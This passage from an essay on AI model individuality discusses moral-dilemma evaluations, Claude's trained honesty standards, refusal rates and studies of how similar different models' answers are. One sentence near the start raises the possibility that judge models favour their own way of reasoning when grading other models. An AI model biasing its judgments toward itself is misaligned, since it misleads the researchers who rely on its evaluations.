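Some of these labels may be wrong. A model that does whatever the user asks will look outcome-oriented whenever the user asks it to break a rule for a good result. The traditional trolley dilemma has the same problem. Scenarios in which breaking the rule achieves nothing would distinguish an outcome-oriented Grok from an obedient one. At least two of the judges were also among the models being judged, and they might favour their own way of reasoning.

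As The Decoder describes them, these differences are mostly house styles. The strictness is shared by a whole generation of Claude models, and Anthropic intended it: its constitution for Claude sets standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those in typical human ethics. Deliberate training doesn't make the difference less real, just as a strict upbringing doesn't make a person's honesty less their own. But an overall refusal rate, like Vera's total of sixteen lies, doesn't show which cases were counted. To show individuality, two models with the same rate would have to refuse different requests, and do so again in new scenarios.

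### How similar the models' answers are

Other research suggests that models are strikingly alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each. They measured similarity as the cosine between the answers' vectors. For 25 leading models, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from .71 to .82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began an advertisement for phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

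Answers to the same request share a subject and a format whatever the models are like, which raises their similarity. Answers to unrelated requests score only .1 to .2, but Jiang's team acknowledge that these aren't a matched comparison for the .71. For a better comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, sorted answers to the same request by their central idea and compared only answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of .70 to .72, about the same as the lower end of Jiang's range, so the least similar models in Jiang's study could have had quite different ideas.

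Schaeffer's team found that 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded .8, a similarity threshold that Jiang's team had used. In one of Jiang's tests, 61% of ordinary pairs exceeded it, so some excess similarity remains. But that test compared answers from the same model, so it shows that models repeat themselves, not that they agree with one another.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled the answers of 25 models to each request and picked out the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight models. All 50 answers would come from one model if every model had a completely distinct voice, and from about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Eight is not close to either number, and interpreting it requires knowing how many of 25 human writers would appear in such a group.

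The content of the metaphors is better evidence of convergence. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. The figure was 90.2% for 43 of the models in Jiang's study. Answers about time were unusually uniform compared with those on the other eleven subjects Schaeffer's team tried. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so we would need human answers to tell whether the models are less varied than people.

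The same experiment contains a clear example of house style. About a sixth of the answers offered several metaphors to choose from, and five of the 15 models produced most of these. This habit makes a model easy to recognise even if its first suggestion is a river, as in the other models' answers. Such habits let a classifier tell models apart almost perfectly even though their answers contain much the same ideas.

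A persona prompt had only a limited effect on the answers. Schaeffer's team told the models that they were a poet known for startling imagery. Across the twelve subjects, the share of answers with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers that didn't fit any one idea. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance.

The similarity of these answers is compatible with Kriegmair and Wulff's results. Models can agree on most things and still depart from the consensus in their own stable ways, and the word ratings show both. Of the results here, Kriegmair and Wulff's bear most directly on individuality, because they separate a model's particular pattern from its general tendencies.

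A model's own pattern could also affect the characters it plays. In the money-sharing game described earlier, different models playing the same characters switched from fair to selfish at different levels of D, so the offers depended on the model as well as the character. Researchers could measure this by having several models play the same hundred characters in the same situations, then calculating how much of the conduct depends on the character and how much on the model. If most of it depends on the model, a town of characters played by one model will share that model's peculiarities. Dividing the characters among ten models would add some variety, but the whole town would still have only ten sets of peculiarities.
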